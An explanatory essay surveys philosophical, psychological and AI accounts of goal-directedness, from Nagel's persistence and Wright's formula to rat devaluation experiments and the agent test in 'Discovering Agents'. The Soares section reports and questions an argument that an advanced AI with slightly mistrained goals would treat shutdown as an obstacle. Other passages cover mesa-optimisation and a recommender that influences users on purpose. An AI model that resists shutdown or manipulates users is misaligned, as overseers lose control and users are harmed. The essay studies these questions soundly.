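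Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, combined plasticity and persistence with a requirement from Sommerhoff that the variables be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The laws of mechanics allow a missile to head towards 10 degrees while the aircraft is at 30, and only the guidance system prevents it. Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. After a long drink the kidneys remove more water from the blood, and after heavy sweating the muscles release more into it.

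### The ball in the bowl

Nagel needed the independence condition because of cases like the ball in the bowl. The ball's behaviour is plastic, because it comes to rest at the bottom from any point on the rim, and persistent, because it rolls back when we push it.

The ball seems to fail the independence condition. In a shallow round bowl, the force that pushes the ball back is roughly

F = −m·g·x / r,

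where m is the ball's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, x is the ball's distance from the centre and r is the radius of the bowl's curve. A 100-gram ball that is 5 cm to the left of centre, in a bowl with r = 50 cm, feels a force of about 0.1 newtons to the right. At that place in that bowl it can't feel any other force, so the displacement and the correction are not independent.

It is much harder to state a general condition that excludes the ball for this reason and keeps the cases Nagel wanted. Bedau goes through the possible readings of Nagel's requirement in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Four of these readings fail as follows.

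| What the condition might require | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the end state | It admits a pendulum with a steel bob that swings above a magnet |
| The independent restoring forces also work in coordination | It excludes the regulation of blood water, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the blood |
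| The corrections are independent of the disturbances | It excludes most real goal-directed systems, because a working one matches its corrections to the disturbances |

Nagel's last version allows for the match between disturbance and correction, provided that the system itself brings it about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms, so their normal relation depends on how the machine is built. Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl. If we smash it, displacing the marble no longer produces a force towards the centre, so that relation also depended on the system's construction.

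Unhitching the governor leaves the engine's speed and the arms' position free to take any value, whereas smashing the bowl only removes the restoring force. We could therefore require that the link can be cut while both ends are kept, but a door with a spring that pulls it shut also meets this requirement. If we unhook the spring, the door can stand at any angle and the spring can have any length.

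A better condition is that the energy for the correction must not come from the disturbance. When we push the ball up the side of the bowl, our push supplies the energy that brings it back, and the same is true of the door and the pendulums. In the steam engine, the energy comes from the boiler, and the deviation in speed only determines how much of it the engine receives. The thermostat, the missile and the kidneys still qualify as goal-directed under this condition, but it has more to do with the old distinction between active and passive behaviour than with independence. A candle flame that recovers from a draught by burning its own wax might still qualify too.

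Bedau concludes that no condition of this kind will work, because it leaves out value. He argues that a system that returns to equilibrium is not goal-directed if returning benefits nothing and nobody. He imagines a creature with a marble-and-bowl organ that helps it keep its balance. The marble moves just as it would in an ordinary bowl, but he counts it as part of a goal-directed system. His view explains why we readily say that the organ is *for* something, but it is less convincing about goal-directedness, since a thermostat in an abandoned house corrects the temperature just as it did when people lived there. Value seems to matter more to a thing's function than to what its behaviour is directed toward.

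### Guidance from a surrounding field

One can also accept that the ball is goal-directed to a small degree. McShea (2023) does so in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, partly because he sees no principled way to distinguish behaviour that results from natural law from behaviour due to an independent mechanism. A speed governor is such a mechanism, but it obeys the laws of nature as strictly as a ball does.

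McShea's *field theory* explains what makes persistence and plasticity possible. A small entity moves inside a much larger structure, the field, which is present wherever the entity might wander and changes slowly compared with it. A young sea turtle imprints on the earth's magnetic field near the beach where it hatched. If a current drags the adult off course, it can still use the field to find its way back. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the ship, and for a bacterium it may be a gradient of food in the water. A field need not be continuous, so a row of markers leading ships into a harbour also counts.

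McShea presents this as a claim about how known systems work, not as a definition. A car could in principle reach its destination with every turn of the wheel programmed in advance, but the slightest error would ruin the journey. In *Freedom and purpose in biology* (2016), he adds that goal-directedness arises when an entity is partly free to wander and partly directed by its field. A train has almost no freedom to leave its rails, so it has little to correct.

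Under field theory, even a lineage of birds can count as an entity, with the ecology of its island as the field. The white-throated rail of Madagascar colonised the island of Aldabra and evolved into a flightless bird. The sea later covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the island re-emerged, the rail recolonised it and lost the ability to fly a second time. McShea takes this as plasticity, since the lineage reached the same end from two starts, and concludes that much of evolution is goal-directed to some degree. He does not think that anything intended the result. He is more cautious about people, though, and in *Recent Research* he calls applying the theory to human wants speculative.

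Field theory explains well how a turtle can recover from so many disturbances, but it is less helpful for identifying the turtle's target. Although McShea maintains that only the field can supply information about the goal, two turtles that hatched on different beaches will swim to different places through the same magnetic field, so the difference between their targets is in the turtles. McShea's own example of a neon sign also suggests this, since the sign draws drivers to the restaurant and moths to the sign itself, while a coyote keeps away from both.

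### An empty mouse-hole and a bowl of cream

In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for definitions based on behaviour. First, an animal can be after something that isn't there, as when a cat crouches in front of an empty mouse-hole, like a person searching for a burned letter. Second, if someone happened to bring a bowl of cream, the same crouching would end with the cat drinking it, so a definition has to explain why the mouse is the cat's goal and the cream isn't.

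Braithwaite's definition covers the case of the empty hole, because the variancy contains all the conditions under which the cat *would* catch a mouse, and the actual conditions need not be among them. But this makes the problem of the cream worse. Crouching at the hole would also end in cream under many possible conditions, and if we count them all, the cat is directed toward cream as well.

Sommerhoff's definition distinguishes the two better because it requires the response to change with the circumstances. We can play scratching noises from another hole and see whether the cat moves there, then move the cream to the other side of the room. If the cat follows the scratching and ignores the cream, its position is directively correlated only with the scratching. The experiment works because mice and cream can be in different places, whereas catching a mouse normally also leads to a full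 stomach.

Small animals in freshwater plankton provide a real example of behavior with two possible targets that are correlated. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes this example from the philosopher Larry Wright. The animals move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lights indicate that they respond mainly to brightness, but Okasha thinks the benefit is probably something correlated with brightness, such as avoiding predators. A test of persistence would identify a level of light as their target, while an evolutionary biologist might say that they are hiding from predators.

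Okasha concludes that a system's actual behaviour falls well short of determining its goal, and that considering what it would do in other circumstances may help only somewhat. He prefers to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. He also points out that people often pursue something for a while, fail, and then change their minds or give up. Somebody who drops the piano after three lessons may still have wanted to play it, so persistence can't be necessary for wanting in the ordinary sense. Scheffler suggested explaining some of these cases by the learning that had produced the behaviour.

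### Being able to go wrong

The cat at the empty hole has made a mistake, whereas a ball never does, even if it surprises us by catching on a chip in the glaze and stopping halfway down. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) base their account of goal-directedness in living things on this contrast. They start from a formula of Nagel's, in which a part has a function if it contributes to a goal of the system. They add that the system must act on its surroundings, and that its actions can be accurate or inaccurate, and timely or late.

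Hill and colleagues use blood clotting as their main example. Platelets, the cells that start a clot, respond not to the injury itself but to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes to the blood. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*, a physical sign of whatever the action is meant to deal with. The marker usually appears with an injury, but a fatty plaque in an artery can present the same sequence without one, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

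Animals also use markers to determine when to stop eating. Nutrients take hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. In mammals, stretching of the stomach is one of several signals that end the meal much earlier. Animals that rely on markers can also be deceived, as when a Venus flytrap attracts flies with a smell like food.

A purely behavioural test, based on persistence and plasticity, would count the trap as the fly's target, because flies may reach it from many directions and correct their course on the way. On the account in *Mistakes in action*, the fly's action is directed toward food and the trap is an error. That seems the more natural description, and the account also covers Scheffler's cat, which responds to signs of a mouse and not to the mouse.

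There is a risk of circularity, because we can call the clot on the plaque a mistake only if we already know that clotting is directed toward preventing blood loss. Hill and colleagues avoid this by starting from what keeps an organism alive, which biologists can investigate independently. This works for platelets, but a missile that chases a flare is not alive, and its standard of success comes from the people who built it. Oderberg (2025), who proposes the ability to make mistakes as a test for life, accepts a similar consequence and treats what artefacts do as derived from their makers and users.

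### Targets, basins and bits

AI researchers later studied these questions in terms of optimisation. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a physical process that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations" from a wide range of starting points, called the *basin*, despite disturbances on the way. For a heated room, the basin might be every temperature from −10 to 35 °C and the target set everything between 19 and 21 °C. Flint considers the room and the heater together, without assuming that one part is an agent that optimises the rest.

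The target set has to be much smaller than the basin. Every animal ends up dead from many starting points, but death is not a small target because a dead animal can be in so many different states. The ball in the bowl does meet the definition, with the whole bowl as its basin and the bottom as its target. *Defining optimization* calls cases like this "boring optimization". Flint's essay also considers whether a small change would give the system a different target. Turning a dial changes the heater's target, but changing the ball's target would take a bowl of another shape.

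Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a way to put a number on how small a target a system has hit. It requires a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them by preference. We count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened, and divide by the total:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes).

If the result is among the best 1 in 1,024, the system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. Twenty bits corresponds to about one in a million.

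The simulated mouse has two equally likely outcomes, getting the cheese and missing it. Getting it scores −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, and missing it scores −log₂(2/2) = 0. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese averages 1 bit, and a mouse that moves at random averages half a bit. On any single run, a random mouse that happens to get the cheese also scores 1 bit.

The ball's score depends on choices we make. If we divide the bowl into 1,024 patches of equal area, rank them from lowest to highest, and the ball stops in the lowest, it scores 10 bits. With 1,048,576 patches, it scores 20 bits for the same behaviour. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares several such measures using a *default distribution*, which describes what we would expect if the system did nothing or took some standard action. If our default is a random place in the bowl, the ball still scores 10 bits with 1,024 patches.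 If our default is what balls do when nobody interferes, every outcome is the bottom and the score is zero. The ball then no longer counts as an optimiser, but only because we decided beforehand to treat its rolling as normal.

### The bottle cap

Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* gives two counterexamples to another definition, on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap, an example Filan credits to Abram Demski, keeps far more water in the bottle than there would be without it, but it is just a rigid object. Without his liver, Filan would be dead and earning nothing, but his liver is not optimising his bank balance.

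Requiring persistence excludes both the bottle cap and the liver. If we unscrew the cap, it stays off. A reader of Filan's essay contrasted it with a superintelligent cap that would use its manufacturing arms to stay on. The liver responds to changes in the blood, but it would carry on as before if a thief emptied Filan's bank account.

Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the comparison also fails in the other direction, because a system can optimise something that would have been just as high without it. For example, a room may have a main thermostat and a backup that switches on only if the main one fails. Removing the main thermostat would leave the room just as warm, but it is still the one controlling the temperature.

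Filan thinks a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system, partly for a practical reason. Someone who trains a neural network may get one that does its own optimising, toward something slightly different from what the training rewarded. It would be better to discover this from the code than by running the network and watching what it does. When he later reviewed the essay, he knew of no definition that made this possible.

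### Soares on wanting and long tasks

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares used persistence and plasticity to define wanting. He says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the AI. Adapting a remark of Yudkowsky's, he notes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

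Soares then argues that wanting in this sense comes with skill at long tasks. A months-long project will run into unforeseen problems. A system that switched targets at each one would rarely finish, so a system that finishes reliably must keep returning to some target, as the definition requires. He regards this claim as close to a tautology, and wanting as a matter of degree. A strong chess program already has a little of it, because it steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent does.

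Soares adds, with admittedly less argument, that an AI's target need not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people pursue good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented birth control. He expects that if an advanced AI also pursued something slightly different from what its developers intended, it would treat their attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

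A system's ability to complete long tasks is weaker evidence that it will resist shutdown than that it wants something. Nagel's persistence holds only within limits, and a system can overcome one kind of obstacle while ignoring another. A sat-nav finds a new route after every wrong turning but does nothing to stop us from switching it off. Soares can reply that months of work in the open world require a much more general ability to overcome obstacles than navigation does. But whether that ability extends to overcoming interference by the people in charge depends on what the system learned to do when they interrupted it.

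A system may also pursue a target only for as long as the task lasts. A language model that works round every bug in a program wants the program to run, in Soares's sense. If the user cancels the job and asks for a poem, the same model may pursue the poem just as persistently. A long project can also be split into many short jobs that people hand out and check, as when generations of masons built a cathedral. The persistence then belongs to the organisation, and each worker, human or artificial, may need very little.

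Another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, questioned whether the claim could be tested. He said models were already improving at longer tasks, so he asked Soares to name a task that they would not be able to do until they started to want things. If we take success at long tasks as our evidence of wanting, the two will rise together whatever happens. We would have to measure persistence separately, for example by blocking a model's route in a five-minute task to see if it looks for another, and then cancelling the task to see if it stops.

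## Behaviour that changes when its consequences change

When a user cancels a coding job and the model stops work, the bugs are still there and the model could still fix them. Only what fixing them would achieve has changed. Several philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists define goal-directedness by this kind of response. For them, a system is directed toward an outcome if it acts as it does because of how the action affects that outcome, and would act differently if that effect changed.

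### Wright's formula

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright put the idea into a short formula. A system does B for the sake of G if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The ball in the bowl meets only the first condition. Its rolling tends to bring it to the bottom, but it rolls because of gravity and the slope, and would start rolling the same way if its path ended somewhere else.

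In the second condition, "tends" refers to what B does in general. This tendency can affect the present through the past, so the condition does not require a future effect to cause a present action. A rat presses a lever now because it learned from earlier presses that brought pellets. Natural selection explains why a newly hatched gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, since chicks that pecked there in earlier generations got fed and left descendants. A thermostat switches the heater on in the cold because an engineer knew that this would warm the room and wired it that way.

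The formula also deals with Scheffler's cat. The cat crouches at a mouse-hole because doing so tends to lead to catching mice, even if today's hole is empty. If someone brings a bowl of cream while it is crouching, the cat gets cream, but that isn't why it was crouching.

Wright gave a similar account of functions. On his account, hearts have the function of pumping blood because they are there as a result of pumping it. Twenty years later, in *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged that much of the literature since Wright had in effect refined his idea, including work by people who did not think they were refining it.

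### A leaking hose and a man made by lightning

In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse published some cases that are awkward for Wright's account. In one, a scientist notices a break in the rubber hose connecting a laser to a supply of chlorine gas, but he breathes in the gas and passes out before he can repair it. The leak continues because it knocked him out, so on Wright's account knocking him out should be its function. In another case, a hornet in a woodshed survives because its buzzing frightens off the farmer who would have killed it.

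One reply is that Wright's "because" should refer to a process that starts with several variants and keeps the ones with a certain effect. Learning and natural selection do this, and so does an engineer who compares designs. The leak doesn't qualify because there were no other variants to select it from.

We can also use an experiment to rule out the leak as goal-directed. Suppose a fan carries the gas out of the window, so that the leak no longer affects the scientist, and a pill puts him to sleep instead. The hose still leaks, because the leak depends on his being unconscious, whatever the cause. But if pellets fall into a goal-directed rat's cage just as often whether or not it presses the lever, the rat should lose its reason for pressing.

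A harder case for Wright is a creature with no history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact copy of him. The copy walks off towards Davidson's house and seems to be trying to get home. But nobody designed it, it has learned nothing, and it has no ancestors, so none of the three processes can supply the "because" that Wright's account requires.

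Ruth Garrett Millikan, who also explains functions by their history, objects to treating this kind of question as an analysis of what people mean by a word. People talked about water for thousands of years without knowing that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. Similarly, William Harvey announced the function of the heart in 1616 without knowing about natural selection, which critics cite against historical accounts. If a theory of functions is meant to explain what functions are, as chemistry explained what water is, our reaction to an imaginary copy is weak evidence about them.

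That is a reasonable defence of a theory of functions, but a better reply for goal-directed behaviour is to let the "because" refer to how the creature works now. If the copy turns round when we tell it that Davidson has moved, its walking depends on where it takes the walk to lead. We can establish this quickly without knowing anything about the copy's past, so its walk may have a goal even if its heart has no function.

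### Making the food worthless

Animal psychologists had a similar problem explaining why the rat presses its lever. The rat may press because it wants pellets and knows that pressing produces them. Or each pellet may have strengthened a connection between the sight of the cage and the movement of pressing, so that the cage now triggers the movement whether or not the rat knows what pressing produces. The lecture *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* points out that both explanations predict that a rewarded rat will press more, so watching it press more can't show which is right.

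In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether rats press a lever because they want the food it produces. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind regardless of whether they pressed. They then made one of the foods unattractive by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. For some rats this was the earned food, and for the others it was the other food. All the rats therefore had the same experience of illness, but only some had reason to avoid what the lever produced. After several pairings of the earned pellets with illness, rats ate fewer of them.

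Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food. Psychologists call this an *extinction test*. The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others.

The test works only because no food arrives. If unpleasant pellets had kept arriving, each one would have punished the press before it, so even a rat that knew nothing about the consequences of pressing could have learned to press less. Without them, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. This procedure is called *outcome devaluation*.

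A more recent experiment, *Stimulus control of habits*, shows why it matters that the test is run without food. Rats learned to earn sucrose pellets by pressing whichever of two levers matched a signal. Some were then given lithium chloride to put them off the pellets. These rats ate far fewer pellets, but in the extinction test, when pressing produced no food, they pressed as much as rats that had received harmless injections of salt water. They pressed less than those rats only when pressing produced pellets again, so a test run only with food would have made their pressing look goal-directed.

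Lever pressing did not stop altogether in the 1981 experiment. Dickinson later recalled that some of it had seemed "impervious to outcome devaluation", and that he and Adams suspected it was habitual. But if the pressing was a habit, it should not have declined at all, and if it was goal-directed, it should have stopped. The lecture resolves this by using "habitual" and "goal-directed" to describe processes rather than actions. Both processes can contribute to the same press.

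#### What the rat has to find out

The result also depends on how the rat learns that the food has become bad. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and became ill once afterwards. The rats went on pressing as usual unless they were allowed to taste the sugar water again before the test. The illness had changed how it would taste to them, but they had to taste it to find this out. However, the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats responded less even without such tasting.

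Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close the action was to the reward. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in order, a lever press and a chain pull, with the order reversed for half of them. During the session with sugar water, the rats performed each action about five to seven times a minute. Eight rats received lithium chloride straight afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar water. In the next day's extinction test, the rats injected straight after the session performed the final action less often than the others did, but not the first. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar water again made rats perform the first action less often but did not affect the final one.

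On their interpretation, the smell and sight of food directly pull the rat towards actions close to the food, and this pull weakens as soon as the food has caused illness. A more distant action depends on the food's value as the rat has experienced it. If they are right, a drop in responding after devaluation doesn't always show that the animal knows what its action produces. It may just find the place where the food arrives less attractive. The groups were small, but the same thing happens with hunger. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats that were no longer hungry pressed for food as much as hungry ones, unless they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry.

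### Rewards that arrive anyway

Devaluation changes how much the rat values the outcome. To test whether a rat also responds to the connection between its action and the outcome, experimenters can provide the outcome even when the rat doesn't act. The psychologist L. J. Hammond did this in 1980 with thirsty rats. At first, a rat had a certain chance of getting water in each second in which it pressed a lever, and no chance in the other seconds. Hammond then made the chance the same whether or not the rat pressed. The rats pressed less, even though pressing still produced water as often as before.

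The strength of the connection, or *contingency*, is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

If pressing a lever gives a rat a 0.05 chance of water in a given second, and water never comes without a press, ΔP is 0.05. If free water then arrives with the same probability when the rat doesn't press, ΔP falls to zero, and the rat gets about three drops a minute whatever it does. Experimenters call adding free water in this way *contingency degradation*.

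Free water could reduce pressing simply because a rat that is drinking has less time to press. Later experiments therefore gave rats two actions that earned two different foods, then provided only one of the foods for free. The rats mainly reduced the action that earned the free food, whereas time spent eating should have reduced both actions.

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson based two conditions for calling an animal's action intentional on these tests. The action must depend on a belief about its effect and on a desire for that effect. Contingency degradation tests for the belief, and devaluation tests for the desire.

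These conditions exclude some behaviour that looks goal-directed. In an experiment published in 1986, Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway with a cup of food that moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as fast. A chick could get the food only by walking away from it and letting the cup catch up. The chicks kept chasing the cup. In an ordinary yard, a chick running to its food passes every test of persistence and plasticity, because it sets off from anywhere and goes round obstacles. But the experiment suggests that the chick's running doesn't depend on whether it brings the food closer.

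We should be careful with this conclusion, because the chicks may have had a belief that was hard to change. People struggle to steer a bicycle whose handlebars turn the wheel the wrong way, even though they know what steering is for. A failure to adapt is stronger evidence if the animal can adapt other actions to equally strange rules.

### Practice and habit

In 1982 Adams reported that the effect of devaluation depends on how much the rats have practised. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that the amount of training also affected how strongly rats responded to what they had learned about pellets when they were not hungry.

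If this is right, the same movement by the same animal in the same cage can be goal-directed one week and a habit the next. Practice makes the rat press faster and more steadily, so it looks more determined to get the food even if its pressing has become a habit.

*A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) describes behaviour as produced jointly by a goal-directed system and a habitual one. In this theory, the goal-directed system depends on the correlation between how fast the animal responds and how often it gets the reward. A well-practised rat presses a lever at a nearly constant rate, so it rarely experiences what happens when it doesn't press and gets little evidence that pressing makes a difference. This would explain why practice can weaken an action's dependence on its outcome, and why habits develop less easily in people who keep choosing between two actions with different rewards.

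Habits have been hard to produce in people by practice alone. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018. In each experiment, they trained people either briefly or for much longer, then devalued an outcome. The people with more training were no more likely to continue the action that produced it. One of the tasks was based on a 2009 study in which people who had practised for three days kept responding for a snack after eating their fill of it.

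The simplest explanation is that a few days of pressing keys in a laboratory is not much practice for an adult, who also knows that the experimenter is watching. Or people may form habits but override them when they have time to think. In a 2019 study by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, people practised pressing particular keys in response to particular symbols, then had to learn new keys for some of the symbols. Those with several days of practice often pressed the old key when they had to respond very quickly, but pressed the correct one when they had a little longer. So whether people pass a devaluation test may depend partly on how much time they have to respond.

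### Stored values and planning

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained these findings with two methods from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The *model-free* method stores a number for each action and adjusts it after every reward. The *model-based* method stores a model of what each action leads to, and uses it to work out the action's value when it needs to choose.

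Suppose that a rat can press a lever for a pellet worth 10 or pull a chain for sugar water worth 6. A learner that uses stored values changes them by the rule

new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value).

After enough training, the lever has a stored value of 10 and the chain has 6, so the learner presses the lever. A planner values pellets at 10 and its model connects the lever with pellets, so it also presses the lever, and an observer couldn't tell the two apart by watching.

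Then the pellets make the animal ill, while the lever is out of reach, and their value falls to −5. When the lever comes back, the planner calculates −5 for pressing and 6 for pulling, and it pulls the chain without making a single press. The other learner still has 10 stored for the lever. Its stored value changes only when it presses:

| Presses in the test | No food arrives, pellets still good | No food arrives, pellets now bad | Bad pellets arrive |
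|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.1 | already pulling the chain |

Without food, the stored value falls at the same rate whether the pellets are good or bad, so a drop in pressing during an extinction test does not by itself show that an animal is goal-directed. The evidence comes from comparing animals for which the food is bad with animals for which it is still good. In the last column, bad pellets arrive and the learner switches to the chain after two presses, though it still stores no information about what the lever produces.

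Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that animals can both plan and use stored values, and rely on whichever is less uncertain at the time. Planning makes better use of a few experiences, while stored values become reliable after many and need little calculation. This predicts Adams's result that practice makes lever pressing less sensitive to devaluation of the reward.

The two-action chain of Balleine and colleagues tests this theory, which predicts that an action further from the reward will be less sensitive to devaluation because planning over several steps is more error-prone. The first experiment fits that prediction, since only the final action declined. But the first action also declined after the rats tasted the sugar water again, and a stored value for that action could not have changed while the rats were only drinking. So the rats were apparently planning that action all along, using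 an out-of-date value for the sugar.

A system can also pass a devaluation test without planning step by step. For each action, it could store which outcomes usually follow in the end, and look up their current values when it chooses. Suppose a lever opens a door that leads to a box of pellets. This kind of learner stops pressing the lever once pellets make it ill. But suppose instead that pellets are still good, and somebody takes the lever away, reroutes the door to an empty box, and lets the learner walk through it. When the lever returns, the learner will press it, because it has stored a link from the lever to pellets and hasn't pressed the lever since the change. A planner would combine "the lever opens the door" with "the door leads to an empty box" and not press it.

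### Finding agents by changing their world

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn this idea into a definition that does not depend on levers or food. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They contrast a firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm sets the price that maximises its profit, and would set another if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

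The test uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph pairs each ordinary variable with a *mechanism* variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The worked example is another mouse in a grid, this time with three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse cannot see the cheese, but it has had many trials to learn where the cheese usually is.

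The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese, and each affects the next. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. The mechanism for position is the probability that the mouse goes where it intended, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese by ending up on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is on the left. The probability is

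0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

Choosing left gives it the remaining 0.3. If we change the two mechanisms, the best choice changes as well:

| Probability of going where it intended | Probability that cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
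| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from where it aimed, so it does best to aim left to reach the right side. Hershberger's chicks faced much the same task.

The procedure for finding agents has three stages:

1. Hold every variable fixed except two, change one of the two, and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow. Doing this for every pair, mechanisms included, shows that the mouse's policy depends both on the ice and on where the cheese tends to be.
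2. Cut some of the links between ordinary variables, with the mouse's knowledge, and see which arrows between mechanisms survive. If somebody hands out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. It therefore cared about its position only as a means to something else. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to where the cheese is, which shows that it had been responding in order to get the cheese.
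3. Label the variables. Getting the cheese is what the mouse values for its own sake, so it is a *utility*. The choice is a *decision*, because its policy adapts to changes in how that utility comes about and stops adapting when the choice has no effect.

The last requirement also excludes Boorse's hose, which keeps leaking while the scientist is unconscious even if the leak has no effect on him.

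Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, including that agents know about each change, respond to it optimally and don't switch policy without a reason. When the assumptions don't hold, the procedure can make mistakes. For example, if a person and a robot assistant share the same utility, it attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

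The test in *Discovering Agents* is more lenient than Adams and Dickinson's extinction test in that a change to a mechanism lasts for many trials, and the mouse can learn from them before anyone measures its policy. A learner with stored values would therefore pass, because bad pellets would soon make it change to the chain, but it would fail the extinction test. *Discovering Agents* tests whether the system eventually adapts, while the extinction test checks whether it already has the knowledge it needs to adapt.

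#### Influencing people on purpose

This test can be used to distinguish influence that a system has by accident from influence it has been adapted to exert. Suppose a recommender learns to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users, rather than their actual clicks. If its developers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to content would change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender can then be said to influence its users in a goal-directed way, although earlier work had suggested that it would have no incentive to change their opinions.

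The answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the mouse seems to value its position for its own sake. Some reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward that each action will bring. In a detailed graph, these are two agents. The actor wants a high rating from the critic, and the critic wants accurate predictions. In a coarser graph, they form one agent that wants reward.

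MacDermott and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. We can write essentially the same causal model with or without the additional variables, and the procedure finds an agent in one version of the mouse example but not in the other. They also regard the procedure as theoretical rather than practical. Their own measure uses an ordinary causal graph, so it doesn't need to distinguish mechanisms from other variables.

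The objection is right about the formalism, but an experimenter has a natural way to tell ordinary variables from mechanisms. Moving the cheese in one trial changes an ordinary variable, while moving it in every trial, so that the mouse can learn its new location, changes a mechanism. Kenton and colleagues suggest this reading themselves, and it works for anything that repeats the same task many times. For a decision made once in a lifetime, such as whether to emigrate, we would have to tell the person about the change instead.

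### Thermostats, trained policies and their makers

A thermostat compensates for cold weather, but it does not adapt if someone replaces its heater with a cooler. When the room is cold, it still switches the device on, and it keeps the device on as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it responds to changes in the temperature but not to a change in what its own action does. Under the feedback definition, the same thermostat is directed toward its set-point.

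*Discovering Agents* then considers the thermostat together with the process that designed it. This larger system does adapt, and therefore counts as an agent, because the designers would have wired the thermostat the other way round if they had known that the device would cool the room. The paper treats most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. Once training ends, the policy usually stays fixed and will not adapt to a change in its effects, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. So the training process is an agent, and in general the finished policy by itself is not.

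A system easily counts as an agent if we include whatever created it. A plumber who picks out a rock to block a pipe would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together are an agent. This seems true, but it tells us about the plumber rather than the rock. Kenton and colleagues accept the general point and consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. In Wright's terms, design or training is the "because". The two approaches differ over Davidson's copy, which has no creation process to include. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the copy is an agent by itself if it adapts when we tell it about the move.

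The two verdicts have different uses for a safety engineer. We should include training when we want to explain why a trained system behaves as it does. But to predict what the system will do when its actions start to have new effects, we should assess the finished system alone, because it will have to adapt without its makers' help.

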